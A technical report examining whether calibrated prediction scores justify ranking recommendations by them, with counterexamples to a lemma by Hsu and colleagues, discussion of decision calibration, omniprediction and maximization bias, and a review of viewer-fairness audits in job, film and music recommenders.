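Once a site has corrected its scores, it ranks items by them. Hsu and colleagues state a lemma that if each score is an accurate probability, the item with the highest score is the best one to show. This lemma is their only formal support for applying calibration to viewers. It is false if its main assumption is taken as the formula states it, but true under a stricter reading.

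### The lemma and its proof

Suppose Dana opens her page of jobs. Let $X$ be all the data the site has about her, and let $f_k^j$ be its score for outcome $k$, such as an application, if it shows her item $j$. The outcome $Y_k^j$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The site multiplies the scores by its preference weights $\alpha_k$ and shows the one item with the largest total, $\sum_k\alpha_kf_k^j$. Dana's own weights, $\alpha_k^*$, express how much she values each outcome. Her *utility* is the expected value of $\sum_k\alpha_k^*Y_k^j$ for the item she sees, given $X$.

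The lemma assumes that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_k^j\mid f_1^j,\dots,f_K^j\big]=f_k^j$$

for each of the $K$ outcomes. It also assumes that all weights are positive and that retrieval has some chance of returning any item that could get a score. It concludes that the weights $\alpha=c\,\alpha^*$, for any positive number $c$, maximize Dana's utility. In other words, a site with calibrated scores that knows what Dana wants can't do better than to weight the scores accordingly and show her the item at the top.

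The first half of the proof defines the best item as the one with the highest expected value of $\sum_k\alpha_k^*Y_k^j$ given that item's own scores. Calibration makes this expected value equal to $\sum_k\alpha_k^*f_k^j$. The site's total is $c$ times this value, and multiplying by $c$ doesn't change the order, so the site shows the best item.

In the second half, Hsu and colleagues argue that any other weights will sometimes pick a worse item. Suppose Dana values an application five times as much as a click, but the site counts it only twice as much. Job A has a click score of 0.5 and an application score of 0.1, and job B has scores of 0.2 and 0.2. Job B is better for Dana, by 1.2 to 1.0, but the site's totals are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so it shows A. Choosing B means giving up three clicks for each extra application, and Dana would give up as many as five, but the site's weights allow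 only two. Whenever the two sets of weights aren't proportional, some pair of items will require a trade-off between the two limits like this one. Hsu and colleagues assume that every combination of scores can occur, so the site will eventually have to choose between two such items.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Hsu and colleagues assume calibration "across the entire feature space". That phrase could mean any of three conditions, which differ in what the site holds fixed when it checks the average outcome. Below, $f^j$ is the set of all $K$ scores for item $j$, $Z^j$ is everything the site knows about that item, and $m$ is the number of competing items.

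| Condition | Formula | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Own-score calibration | $\mathbb{E}[Y_k^j\mid f^j]=f_k^j$ | Outcomes match scores on average over all pairs of viewers and items with the same scores |
| Full-list calibration | $\mathbb{E}[Y_k^j\mid f^1,\dots,f^m]=f_k^j$ | Averaged over viewers, no rule that uses only the scores beats showing the top item |
| Full-feature calibration | $\mathbb{E}[Y_k^j\mid X,Z^1,\dots,Z^m]=f_k^j$ | The top item is the best choice for each individual viewer |

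Full-feature calibration implies full-list calibration, which implies own-score calibration. The lemma's formula states own-score calibration, and an example invented for this report shows how little that can guarantee. The example has two equally common types of viewer, two items and one outcome.

| | Item 1: score | Item 1: true rate | Item 2: score | Item 2: true rate | Site shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
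| Viewer A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Item 2 |
| Viewer B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Item 1 |

Every score is calibrated, because item 1 always scores 0.5 and its rate averages 0.5 over the two types, while item 2's scores match its rate for each type. But if the site shows each viewer the item with the higher score, it gets an outcome rate of 0.6 from A and 0.1 from B, an average of 0.35. Choosing at random would give 0.5. If the site calibrated its scores separately for each type of viewer, item 1 would score 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and showing the item with the higher score would give 0.65. With the original scores, the site could also get 0.65 by always showing the item with the lower score.

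The first step of the proof is mistaken because it uses item 1's average over both types of viewer, while the site has to choose between item 1 and item 2 for one particular viewer. The site can tell who that viewer is from item 2's score. When that score is 0.6, the viewer is A, and item 1 is much better for A than its own score indicates. Own-score calibration would be enough if the other items' scores carried no further information about item 1. That is unlikely on a page of recommendations, since all the scores concern the same viewer.

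Calibration within groups of viewers solves the problem if A stands for women and B for men, but not if A and B are two kinds of women. In that case multicalibration would help, provided the collection of groups included both kinds.

### Do the right weights still win?

The example doesn't yet contradict the lemma's conclusion, which is only about weights. With a single outcome, every positive weight gives the same order. With two outcomes, the conclusion can fail as well. Suppose viewers value saving a job and applying for one equally:

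| | Item 1: scores (save, apply) | Item 1: true rates | Item 2: scores, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.6 |
| Viewer B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2 |

Own-score calibration holds again. With both viewers' weights at their true value of 1, the site shows A item 2 (0.9 against 0.8) and B item 1 (0.8 against 0.7). These choices are worth 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B, an average of 0.55.

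With weights of 3 and 1, which misrepresent what everyone wants, item 1 wins for A by 1.6 to 1.5 and item 2 wins for B by 1.7 to 1.6. These choices are worth 1.4 to A and 0.7 to B, an average of 1.05. The wrong weights nearly double the viewers' utility, so the lemma is false as its formula is written. The proof requires every other combination of scores to occur sometimes, but letting them occur rarely wouldn't change this result.

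Full-list calibration rescues the claim on average. Let $\delta$ be any rule that chooses an item from the list of scores, including a rule with different weights. Because the scores are right given the whole list, the rule's average utility is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\alpha_k^*Y_k^{\delta}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\alpha_k^*f_k^{\delta}\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\sum_k\alpha_k^*f_k^{j}\Big],$$

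and the site achieves the right-hand side by serving with the viewers' own weights. Under full-feature calibration, the same argument works for each viewer separately. That matches the lemma's definition of utility, which is for a viewer with given features.

The repaired lemma is correct, but its assumption is much harder to meet. Full-feature calibration means the scores are the true probabilities given everything the site knows. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), which is about what calibration offers people who act on predictions, points out that ordinary calibration is strictly weaker.

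Full-list calibration is more modest, but the data it needs grow quickly with the number of scores. Lu and colleagues report that multicalibrating $d$ predicted averages jointly to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$ examples in the worst case. For two items with two outcomes each, $d$ is 4, and halving the error takes 64 times as much data. LinkedIn's search rescores an average of 130 items at busy times and makes several predictions for each job, so no site of this kind could check every combination of scores.

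### Conditions that the formula leaves out

Even perfect probabilities lead to the best choice only if the predicted outcomes are what the viewer values. In Hsu and colleagues' running example, the goal is for people to be hired, but the models predict views, clicks and applications. A job with a vague title and an inflated salary could have an accurate click score of 0.6 and still waste the time of everyone who clicks. Some things that matter can't be recorded, such as whether a viewer agrees with a company's mission. If one group cares more about this than another, leaving it out hurts that group more. Hsu and colleagues recommend user research, analyzed separately by group, to find out what the predictions miss.

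The value of one item must also not depend on which others are shown. The lemma avoids this problem by showing only one item, but most pages show several. Suppose a page has room for two jobs, and Dana wants at least one that suits her. Jobs 1 and 2 are near copies, so there is a 0.5 chance that both suit her and a 0.5 chance that neither does. Job 3 is unrelated to them and has a 0.4 chance of suiting her. Showing jobs 1 and 2, which have the highest scores, gives her a 0.5 chance of seeing a job that suits her. Showing jobs 1 and 3 gives her a chance of $1-0.5\times0.6=0.7$, so the site should show job 3 instead of job 2, even though job 2 has a higher score.

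Finally, outcomes under the new ranking must resemble those in the data. Suppose a site has shown night-shift jobs only to people who searched for night work, and 30% of them applied. A model that ignores searches could give these jobs a score of 0.3 for everyone and pass a calibration test on past data. When the site ranks by this score, it will show the jobs to people who never wanted to work at night, and far fewer than 30% will apply. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes the same difficulty in advertising. The training data contain only ads that won earlier auctions, while the model must choose from a much larger pool, including kinds of ad that nobody has seen.

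### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Fan and colleagues study companies that bid for advertising space on behalf of many advertisers. Such a company predicts how likely a user is to click on each ad, picks the ads with the highest predictions and bases its bids on those predictions. If the predictions are too high, it bids too much and may overcharge its clients.

Choosing the ad with the highest prediction creates this error even when the model doesn't overestimate on average. Suppose two ads both have a true click rate of 0.5, and the model independently predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each, with equal probability. The average prediction for each ad is right. But the company picks an ad with a prediction of 0.6 unless both predictions are 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time. The average prediction for the chosen ad is $0.75\times0.6+0.25\times0.4=0.55$. With ten such ads, it would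 be almost exactly 0.6. Fan and colleagues call this *maximization bias*, and decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*.

Noise in the scores can harm the user by making the site show a worse ad, though it does no harm when the ads are equally good. Suppose an established job has an accurate score of 0.55, and a new job with a true rate of 0.5 is equally likely to score 0.6 or 0.4. The site shows the new job only when its score is too high, which is half the time, so the average outcome falls from 0.55 to 0.525.

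These predictions are unbiased but not calibrated. They are unbiased because an ad with a true rate of 0.5 has an average prediction of 0.5. Calibration instead compares each prediction with the average rate of the ads that receive it. Ads with a prediction of 0.6 should have an average rate of 0.6, but theirs is 0.5. Calibrating the scores would change every 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5, which would remove the overestimate.

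Full-list calibration rules out the curse because the top item's expected outcome then equals its score. The curse can still occur under own-score calibration, as in the example with viewers A and B, where the items the site shows have an average score of 0.55 but an average outcome of 0.35.

Fan and colleagues correct the bias by pulling all predictions towards their average. They retrain the model several times to measure how much its predictions vary by chance. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variance between ads, each ad's raw prediction moves a fifth of the way to the average. The correction keeps the ads in the same order, so it improves the bids but not the choice of ads. On a large set of real advertising data, the error among selected ads was consistently above 3% without a correction of this kind.

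The errors at the top of a list can also go the other way. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (Sato, 2024) used a dataset in which 1,411 users had been exposed to all 3,327 items, so missing outcomes couldn't distort the results. After a standard correction, the average calibration error was 0.001 over all items but 0.070 among those at the top of users' lists, where high scores were too high and middling scores were too low. This didn't show in the overall figure because most items had scores near zero and middling scores further down the lists were too high.

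To remedy this, Sato fits a separate correction for each group of five ranks, giving higher ranks more weight. In a test on film ratings, one model's predictions for the top 20 films were off by an average of 0.075 stars. A correction fitted to all films raised this to 0.177, and adding Fan and colleagues' method raised it to 0.462. Fitting the correction by rank reduced the average error to 0.026.

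An item's rank gives some information about its rivals' scores, so checking calibration by rank is a practical step towards full-list calibration. In the example with viewers A and B, item 1 has a true rate of 0.1 when its score of 0.5 puts it first and 0.9 when the same score puts it second. Sato corrects the scores without changing the order. To make better choices, a site would have to rank the items again after the correction, and it would need outcomes for items it normally places too low to be noticed.

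### Calibration for the decisions people actually make

Full-list calibration is stricter than necessary if the site will use only a few serving rules. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) develops a weaker condition for a similar problem, in which a company sells predictions of skin disease to clinics that offer different treatments and weigh the risks differently. Full calibration requires that, among patients given the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs at its listed rate. With ten diseases and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible lists.

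Zhao and colleagues ask instead that no clinic be misled about the results of its decisions. Let $\hat p$ be the prediction, $\delta$ a rule that turns predictions into treatments, and $\ell$ the clinic's loss from giving a treatment to a patient with a certain disease. *Decision calibration* requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p))\big]$$

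for every loss and rule in a chosen set, where $Y$ is the patient's real disease and $\hat Y$ is one drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. The left side is the loss the clinic expects, and the right side is the loss it suffers.

The clinic therefore knows in advance how well its rule will do on average, and it can't gain by switching to another rule in the set. The rule that treats the predictions as true has the lowest expected loss by construction, and since expected and real losses are equal for every rule, it also has the lowest real loss. If each clinic chooses among a limited number of treatments, the data needed grow polynomially with the numbers of treatments and diseases, rather than exponentially with the number of diseases.

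The same reasoning applies to a site choosing between several sets of weights. For each set, the site can compare the average scores of the items it would show with their average outcomes. If these averages match for every set, serving with the viewers' true weights is the best option among them. The check needs only a few averages, which a live experiment can supply. In the example with saved jobs and applications, the site would expect a utility of 0.85 from weights of 1 and 1 but get 0.55. From weights of 3 and 1, it would expect 0.75 but get 1.05. Both errors would be obvious, even though the scores pass the test in the lemma.

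The guarantee covers only the rules in the set. Zhao and colleagues consider rules that depend on the prediction alone, so a doctor who also considers the patient's age might do better. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the corresponding result for ordinary calibration, that the best way to turn calibrated predictions into actions is to act as if they were true.

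A later paper, *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), defines calibration error as the payoff that a decision-maker can lose by trusting the predictions. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. Getting wet lowers a person's payoff by 1, and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 0.3. If she trusts the forecast, she carries an umbrella on the 40% days because she expects to lose 0.4 on average without it. She would actually lose only 0.2 on average, so she loses an extra 0.1 on each of those days by trusting the forecast. If carrying an umbrella lowered her payoff by 0.5 instead, she would make the right choice every day and lose nothing by trusting the forecast.

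These results assume that losses are linear in the outcomes. This excludes Dana's wish for at least one suitable job, because her benefit from two jobs isn't the sum of her benefits from each. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to such cases by describing outcomes with more features, such as whether both jobs suit her. If the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, the data needed just to check the condition can grow with the number of features. This problem disappears if she picks better-looking options more often but not always, because a tiny change in the predictions then can't completely reverse her choice.

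*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) adapts the idea to short lists. One of its tests compares a model's predicted chance that the right answer is among its top $K$ choices with how often the answer is there.

### Rankings that fit the evidence

A ranking may harm candidates even if their own scores are perfectly accurate. *Learning from Outcomes* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that works out as follows with 100 applicants in each of three groups. A third of group S would graduate from a university, all of group T1 would, and nobody in group T0 would. A model correctly gives everyone in S a score of 1/3, but it can't distinguish T1 from T0 and gives both 1/2. These scores are calibrated. If the university has 200 places, it will admit all of T1 and T0, including 100 people who will fail, and reject all of S solely because of the errors in the other groups'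 scores.

Dwork and colleagues propose two requirements for rankings, both relative to a collection of groups. *Domination-compatibility* requires that if each member of one group can be paired with a lower-ranked member of another, the first group's success rate must be at least as high as the second's, within a tolerance. The university's ranking fails this requirement because it places T0 above S, although members of T0 succeed less often. *Evidence-consistency*, which is stronger, requires that some set of scores agree with the ranking's order and have the right average in every group in the collection.

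If the groups are fixed in advance, a model can meet both requirements and still rank people badly. Suppose 200 people each have an 80% chance of success and 800 others each have a 50% chance. A model gives the 200 their correct score but assigns each of the others a 1 or 0 at random. The averages are about right in every large group listed beforehand, but about 400 people with a 50% chance now rank above everyone with an 80% chance. Anyone who checked the data for the top 400 would see this at once, but nobody could have listed them as a group before seeing the ranking.

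The solution is to add the groups that the ranking creates, such as everyone at a given rank and the women at that rank. Domination-compatibility and evidence-consistency then become equivalent, apart from a small difference in tolerance. Ranking by multicalibrated scores satisfies both.

Dwork and colleagues also show that tiny errors can reverse a whole ranking. Suppose everyone's true probability is within half a percentage point of 50%, and a model flips each one around 50%, so that 50.3% becomes 49.7%. The model is off by at most one point, but it ranks the best candidate last. This hardly matters to a viewer, since the candidate she sees is at most one point worse than the best, but it can move a candidate from first place to last. Calibration to within a small tolerance therefore protects viewers more than it protects candidates.

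### One score for many decisions

Decision calibration protects the site from regretting its choice among rules that use only the scores. A rule that looks directly at the viewer's features might still beat them all. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, set a higher standard. An *omnipredictor* is a single set of scores that anyone can adapt to their own losses and do about as well as with the best rule in a chosen collection, where the rules may use features. For a loss $\ell$, a collection $\mathcal C$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the requirement is

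$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,k_\ell(p(X)))\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,c(X))\big]+\varepsilon,$$

where $p(X)$ is the score and $k_\ell$ chooses the action that would be best if the score were the true probability. The same $p$ has to work for every loss in a large family. Gopalan and colleagues have in mind a test for an infectious disease, where the same probability might justify letting someone take a walk but not letting them work in a nursing home.

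Suppose a site must decide which members to notify about a job. An application adds 1 to the site's payoff and the annoyance of a notification subtracts 0.6, so the site notifies members with scores above 0.6. In the earlier example, everyone has a score of 0.5, so the site notifies nobody and gains nothing. But young women and older men actually apply 70% of the time, so the simple rule "notify young women" would gain 0.1 on average for each young woman notified. The scores are calibrated for each gender and each age group, but they aren't an omnipredictor for a collection that contains this rule.

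Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibrated scores are omnipredictors for all convex losses that don't change too abruptly. If the collection of groups is rich enough, the guarantee also holds within each subgroup, so a hospital can use a different loss for each age group. Their guarantee can fail for losses that aren't convex.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers those losses too and needs only overall calibration and multiaccuracy. In the notification example, calibration means that the site correctly predicts its gain from notifying everyone above the threshold. Multiaccuracy for young women means that it correctly predicts its gain from notifying young women. The threshold rule's predicted gain is at least as large as any other rule's, because it notifies exactly the members whose scores exceed the cost. Since both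 predictions are correct, the threshold rule actually gains at least as much as notifying young women would.

*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends this approach to more than two possible outcomes, such as ignoring, saving and applying, and shows that the errors in multiaccuracy and calibration simply add up. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) obtains omnipredictors that always give the same case the same score. But *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves that achieving omniprediction through calibration and multiaccuracy together takes more data than necessary.

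Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, add that the added difficulty depends on using the standard measure of calibration error, and that a weaker form of calibration avoids it. They also show that omnipredictors don't have to be calibrated, and that even their average score can be wrong.

Suppose half of all members will apply if notified, and no rule in the collection can tell who they are. A score of 0.5 for everyone is then an omnipredictor. Now raise the score to 1 for those who will apply and leave the others at 0.5. Every changed score moves closer to the truth, so no decision gets worse. If a notification costs 0.3, the site still notifies everyone and gains 0.2 per member. If it costs 0.6, the site notifies those who will apply, instead of nobody. But the new scores are not calibrated, because they average 0.75 and only half of the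 members apply.

The site therefore makes good decisions but incorrectly predicts how good they are. At a cost of 0.3, it predicts a gain of 0.45 per member but gains only 0.2. Casacuberta and colleagues show that calibration becomes necessary if the site must also correctly predict how much better its decisions are than those of any rule in the collection. Their proof compares the site's rule with notifying nobody, which gains zero whatever the members would have done. If the site correctly predicts its advantage over notifying nobody, it also correctly predicts its own gain, which is a form of calibration. It can then work out the gain of every other rule in the collection, which is a form of multiaccuracy.

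*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that even perfectly calibrated scores can be more useful to some people than to others. Suppose every job has a score of 0.5 for both Dana and Omar, and half of the jobs suit each of them. Dana loses 0.5 for each wasted application or missed job, so she loses an average of 0.25 per job whichever jobs she applies for. Omar loses 0.1 for a wasted application and 0.9 for a missed job, so he applies for everything and loses an average of only 0.05 per job. Neither would lose anything if they knew which jobs suited them. The scores are equally accurate for both, but Dana loses five times as much as Omar from the remaining uncertainty.

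## What changes when the viewer makes the decision

Dana lost more than Omar through decisions she made herself after seeing a score of 0.5. Most recommendation pages don't show scores, so Dana would see only the order in which the site lists the jobs. An error in a hidden score harms her only if it changes that order, whereas an error in a score she sees and acts on can lead her directly to a bad decision.

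### Choosing films by a score

Loi and Heitz argue that miscalibrated scores can discriminate against the people who use them. In their example, Ann and Bob use a recommender that shows a score for every film, and both read the score as the probability that they will enjoy it. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, watching one they don't enjoy is worth $-1$ because they could have spent the time better, and skipping a film is worth 0. If the probability of enjoyment is $p$, watching has an expected benefit of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so they should watch whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

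Suppose the films' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Ann's score is always equal to $p$. Her average benefit per film offered is

$$\int_{0.5}^{1}(2p-1)\,dp=0.25,$$

and no other rule would give her more. Bob's scores are wrong, but he doesn't know it. If they are always 0.2 too high, up to a maximum of 1, he watches every film with a true probability above 0.3 and gets

$$\int_{0.3}^{1}(2p-1)\,dp=0.21.$$

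The viewer loses 0.2 on average when he watches a film with a true probability between 0.3 and 0.5. These films make up a fifth of all films.

Errors that never move a score across 0.5 do not harm Bob, but other viewers have different alternatives. A viewer who could read a book worth 0.5 to her should watch a film only if $2p-1$ is above 0.5, which means a probability above 0.75. Raising a film's score from 0.6 to 0.8 does not harm Bob, but it misleads her. With many viewers, almost any miscalibration will mislead someone.

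Loi and Heitz use a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen to argue that Bob's loss is a case of discrimination. Roughly, the site discriminates against Bob if it treats him worse than Ann because he belongs to a socially salient group, such as men, and acts of this type leave that group worse off relative to others. Hostility towards the group, or a belief that it is inferior, can replace the last condition. If a recommender's scores are right for women and wrong for men, men in general will choose worse films than women, and Loi and Heitz conclude that the site discriminates against men.

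### Equal error rates, and a judge who needs no calibration

Loi and Heitz argue that equalizing the error rates of men and women would not solve this. They imagine that the scores lead both groups to watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but that these films have probabilities of about 0.1 for the men and about 0.4 for the women. A man then loses 0.8 with each mistake, and a woman only 0.2.

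The example depends on an unusual definition. It counts a film as a false positive if it was a bad bet, whereas ProPublica's error rates for COMPAS counted what people went on to do. By ProPublica's method the men here have more false positives, since they dislike 90% of the films they wrongly choose and the women dislike 60%. If a group would enjoy a share $\pi$ of all films, its average benefit is

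$$\pi(1-\mathrm{FNR})-(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

so two groups with the same $\pi$ and the same error rates benefit equally.

The conclusion does hold when $\pi$ differs. If both error rates are 0.2 for everyone, viewers who would enjoy half of the films gain $0.5\times0.8-0.5\times0.2=0.3$ per film. Viewers who would enjoy only a fifth gain $0.2\times0.8-0.8\times0.2=0$, which is no better than not using the recommender.

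Loi and Heitz contrast Bob with a judge who decides on parole using two labels, high risk and low risk. The labels come from calibrated scores, but with different cut-offs for men and women, chosen to equalize the error rates. Because men and women reoffend at different rates, the labels can't also be calibrated. The only harm in this model is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who wouldn't reoffend run the same risk of that, so neither group is worse off and, if the judge isn't hostile, there is no discrimination.

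This depends on who is included in the average. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.2 in both means wrongly keeping 10 of every 100 people in the first group in prison and 16 of every 100 in the second. Loi and Heitz average only over people who would not reoffend, because reoffenders may deserve different treatment. Equalizing the average over everybody would require lowering the second group's false positive rate to 0.125, which is also possible without calibrated labels.

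One could also fairly object that the judge began with calibrated scores and only the labels are uncalibrated. Loi and Heitz reply that the label is what affects the prisoner. A judge who decides about other people can choose cut-offs that distribute the harm, but Bob decides for himself and trusts the number he sees. They therefore suggest that recommenders showing raw scores may generally need between-group calibration.

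### Calibrated scores that are no use

Because the definition of discrimination is comparative, the site could stop discriminating against Bob without making him better off. If it added 0.2 to Ann's scores too, both would get 0.21 and between-group calibration would hold. Calibration within groups would help Bob, because it requires the scores to match the outcomes of men and of women, not merely to be wrong by the same amount for both.

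If Bob gets bad scores because the site has few male users to learn from, it is also debatable whether he gets them *because he is a man*. Lippert-Rasmussen's account covers rules that, without justification, make an advantage harder for a group to obtain, so much depends on whether the site has a good excuse. Loi and Heitz accept that miscalibration might be unfair under another definition, or wrong for reasons other than unfairness.

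A more serious problem is that Ann's scores are much better than calibrated. Each one is the exact probability for that film, whereas calibration requires only that the scores be right on average. The same evenly spread films give these results:

| Scores | Calibrated | Average benefit per film |
|---|---|---|
| The exact probability | Yes | 0.25 |
| The exact probability plus 0.2 | No | 0.21 |
| Exact for a random half of the films, 0.5 for the rest | Yes | 0.125 |
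| 0.5 for every film | Yes | 0 |

Bob does better with his distorted scores than Ann would with either of the less informative calibrated ones. Loi and Heitz compare full knowledge with distorted knowledge, so their comparison can't show that the group with calibrated scores is always better off. Real models' scores can also be uninformative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some datasets an AI model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and notes that this can happen even when a model is well calibrated on average.

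Calibration ensures that Ann is no worse off with the scores than without them. She watches only films that score above 0.5, and on average she enjoys more than half of the films at any such score. Bob has no such protection. Suppose his true probabilities of enjoying a film are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so he should skip everything. If his scores are 0.2 too high, he watches 40% of the films and loses an average of 0.08 per film offered. Calibration within groups therefore protects viewers who see the scores from bad advice, but it doesn't make the advice equally useful to women and men.

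### When the viewer sees only the order

Suppose a site hides its scores and mistakenly adds 0.2 to some of them. It adds 0.2 to the score of every job on Bob's page because Bob, the viewer, is male. On Dana's page of people, it adds 0.2 to Omar's score because Omar, a candidate, is male.

| Page | Item | Correct score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's jobs | Job A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bob's jobs | Job B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
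| Bob's jobs | Job C | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dana's people | Priya | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dana's people | Omar | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dana's people | Mei | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Bob's jobs stay in the same order, and he can't tell that anything is wrong. On Dana's page, Omar moves above Priya, and if there is room for only one person, Priya isn't shown. An auditor would find the same error of 0.2 in both cases.

A calibration gap between male and female viewers is therefore not in itself evidence that a ranking harms anyone, and closing the gap may not help. If the site corrects a single score with one conversion table for male viewers and another for female viewers, every item on Bob's page goes through the men's table. His page changes only if the table reverses the order of some scores, as happened for viewers A and B in the example about the lemma on serving.

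An error that applies to all of a viewer's items can still matter. If the site adds up scores for several outcomes, doubling Bob's click scores can reorder his jobs, although adding 0.2 to each click score raises every total equally and leaves the order unchanged. Such errors can also matter when the site uses a fixed cut-off. A site that sends a notification whenever a score exceeds 0.4 would send male members too many, making the same mistake for them that Bob made with the films. If the site could send only a limited number, men and women would be competing for notifications as candidates do, and men would get some that should have gone to women.

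An auditor can find out which case applies by correcting the scores for each group of viewers, ranking the items again and counting how many move. Yu and Saint-Jacques used this method for candidates.

A model can also be calibrated for every group of viewers and still rank jobs poorly for some of them. Suppose a site has one vacancy for a nurse and one for a welder. Half of the men on the site are nurses and half are welders, and the same is true of the women. Everyone has a 60% chance of applying for the job in their own trade and never applies for the other. The model has data on the women's trades, so it scores each woman 0.6 for the job in her trade and 0 for the other. It has no data on the men's trades, so it scores each man 0.3 for both jobs. These scores are calibrated for men and for women, but women always see the right job first, while men see it first only half the time.

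### What quality-of-service audits measure

The usual standard for viewers would catch this. *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (2022) describes a common aim of research on fairness to users, that no group should systematically get a lower-quality or less useful experience than others. Besides AUC, the ranking measures that Hsu and colleagues list for quality-of-service audits include NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant items near the top. If $r_i$ is 1 when the item in position $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, then

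$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the highest value this sum could have}}.$$

If a member would apply for one of the two vacancies, the ranking's NDCG is 1 when that job comes first and 0.63 when it comes second. In the example, the average NDCG is therefore 1 for women and about 0.82 for men. The AUC is 1 for women and 0.5 for men.

LinkedIn's default, according to *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, is to compare each group's results with an absolute minimum instead of requiring equal results. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, report figures that help to explain why a company might want this. They tested seven methods on the listening records of 19,972 users of the music site Last.fm, of whom 4,415 were women. Here are two of the methods, with the NDCG of the first ten recommendations:

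| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| The same most popular tracks for everyone | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| SLIM, which learns similarities between tracks | 0.317 | 0.379 |

SLIM had the best overall result and the widest gap between women and men. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the list of popular tracks, although it gives women far worse recommendations than SLIM does. But a minimum of 0.3 would let SLIM pass even though its recommendations were 16% worse for women than for men by this measure. It makes sense to report both the level and the gap.

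All five personalized methods performed worse for women than for men. One possible reason is that they had less to learn from, since the women had listened to an average of 101 tracks and the men to 153. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) also found lower quality for women and for older users, and attributes part of the difference to how much people use a service and how popular their tastes are. Recommendations can differ in more than accuracy. In a collection of film ratings, *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) found that all but one of the algorithms tested pushed women further towards popular films than men.

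These measures take a click or a play as a sign of satisfaction, but the same behaviour can mean different things in different groups. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*. One of Bing's measures counts a click as successful if the user stays on the page for more than 30 seconds. If older people read more slowly, they will stay longer whether or not they like what they find.

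In two weeks of data covering 32 million searches, older users had better results than younger users on all four measures the team examined. They also made easier searches. For example, 30% of older users searched for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users. The team then compared only near-identical searches, with the same words, results page and final successful click, which left 1.2 million searches. Using this and two other methods, the team found much smaller age differences, with older users slightly more satisfied, and no difference between women and men.

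If Bing gave one group worse results for the same words, or if members of that group more often gave up without finding anything, matching this closely would remove exactly those searches. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that tighter controls make the conclusions less general. One of their other methods adjusts only for how difficult each search is, so it can cover more searches.

### One list for everyone

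LinkedIn's audit of People Also Viewed, its list of related profiles, reports no gap between female and male viewers, "since the model does not use viewer-side features". That reason doesn't support the finding, because a model without these features gives all viewers the same list, which may suit some of them better than others.

Suppose 65% of the people who read a certain profile are men, and the model has to rank two related profiles:

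| | Men who click | Women who click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.295 |
| Profile 2 | 20% | 30% | 0.235 |

The scores are right for viewers as a whole, and profile 1 comes first for everybody. This order is the best for men but the worst for women, who would click on the first profile three times as often if the site swapped the two profiles. Profile 1's score is miscalibrated for both groups, too low for men and too high for women. Leaving out viewer features makes such errors more likely, because the model can't learn that the groups differ, and the larger group has more influence on the order.

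The popular tracks on Last.fm are a real example of one list for everyone. Women and men got slightly different results from it, but the difference of 0.004 could easily be chance. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020) found a clearer effect from differences in taste in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation*. They sorted users of two film sites into ten groups by how popular the films they rated were, and measured how much the mix of genres in their recommendations differed from the mix in their ratings. With every method, including one that recommended the same popular films to everyone, the mismatch was significantly larger for the users with the most unusual tastes than for those with the most popular tastes.

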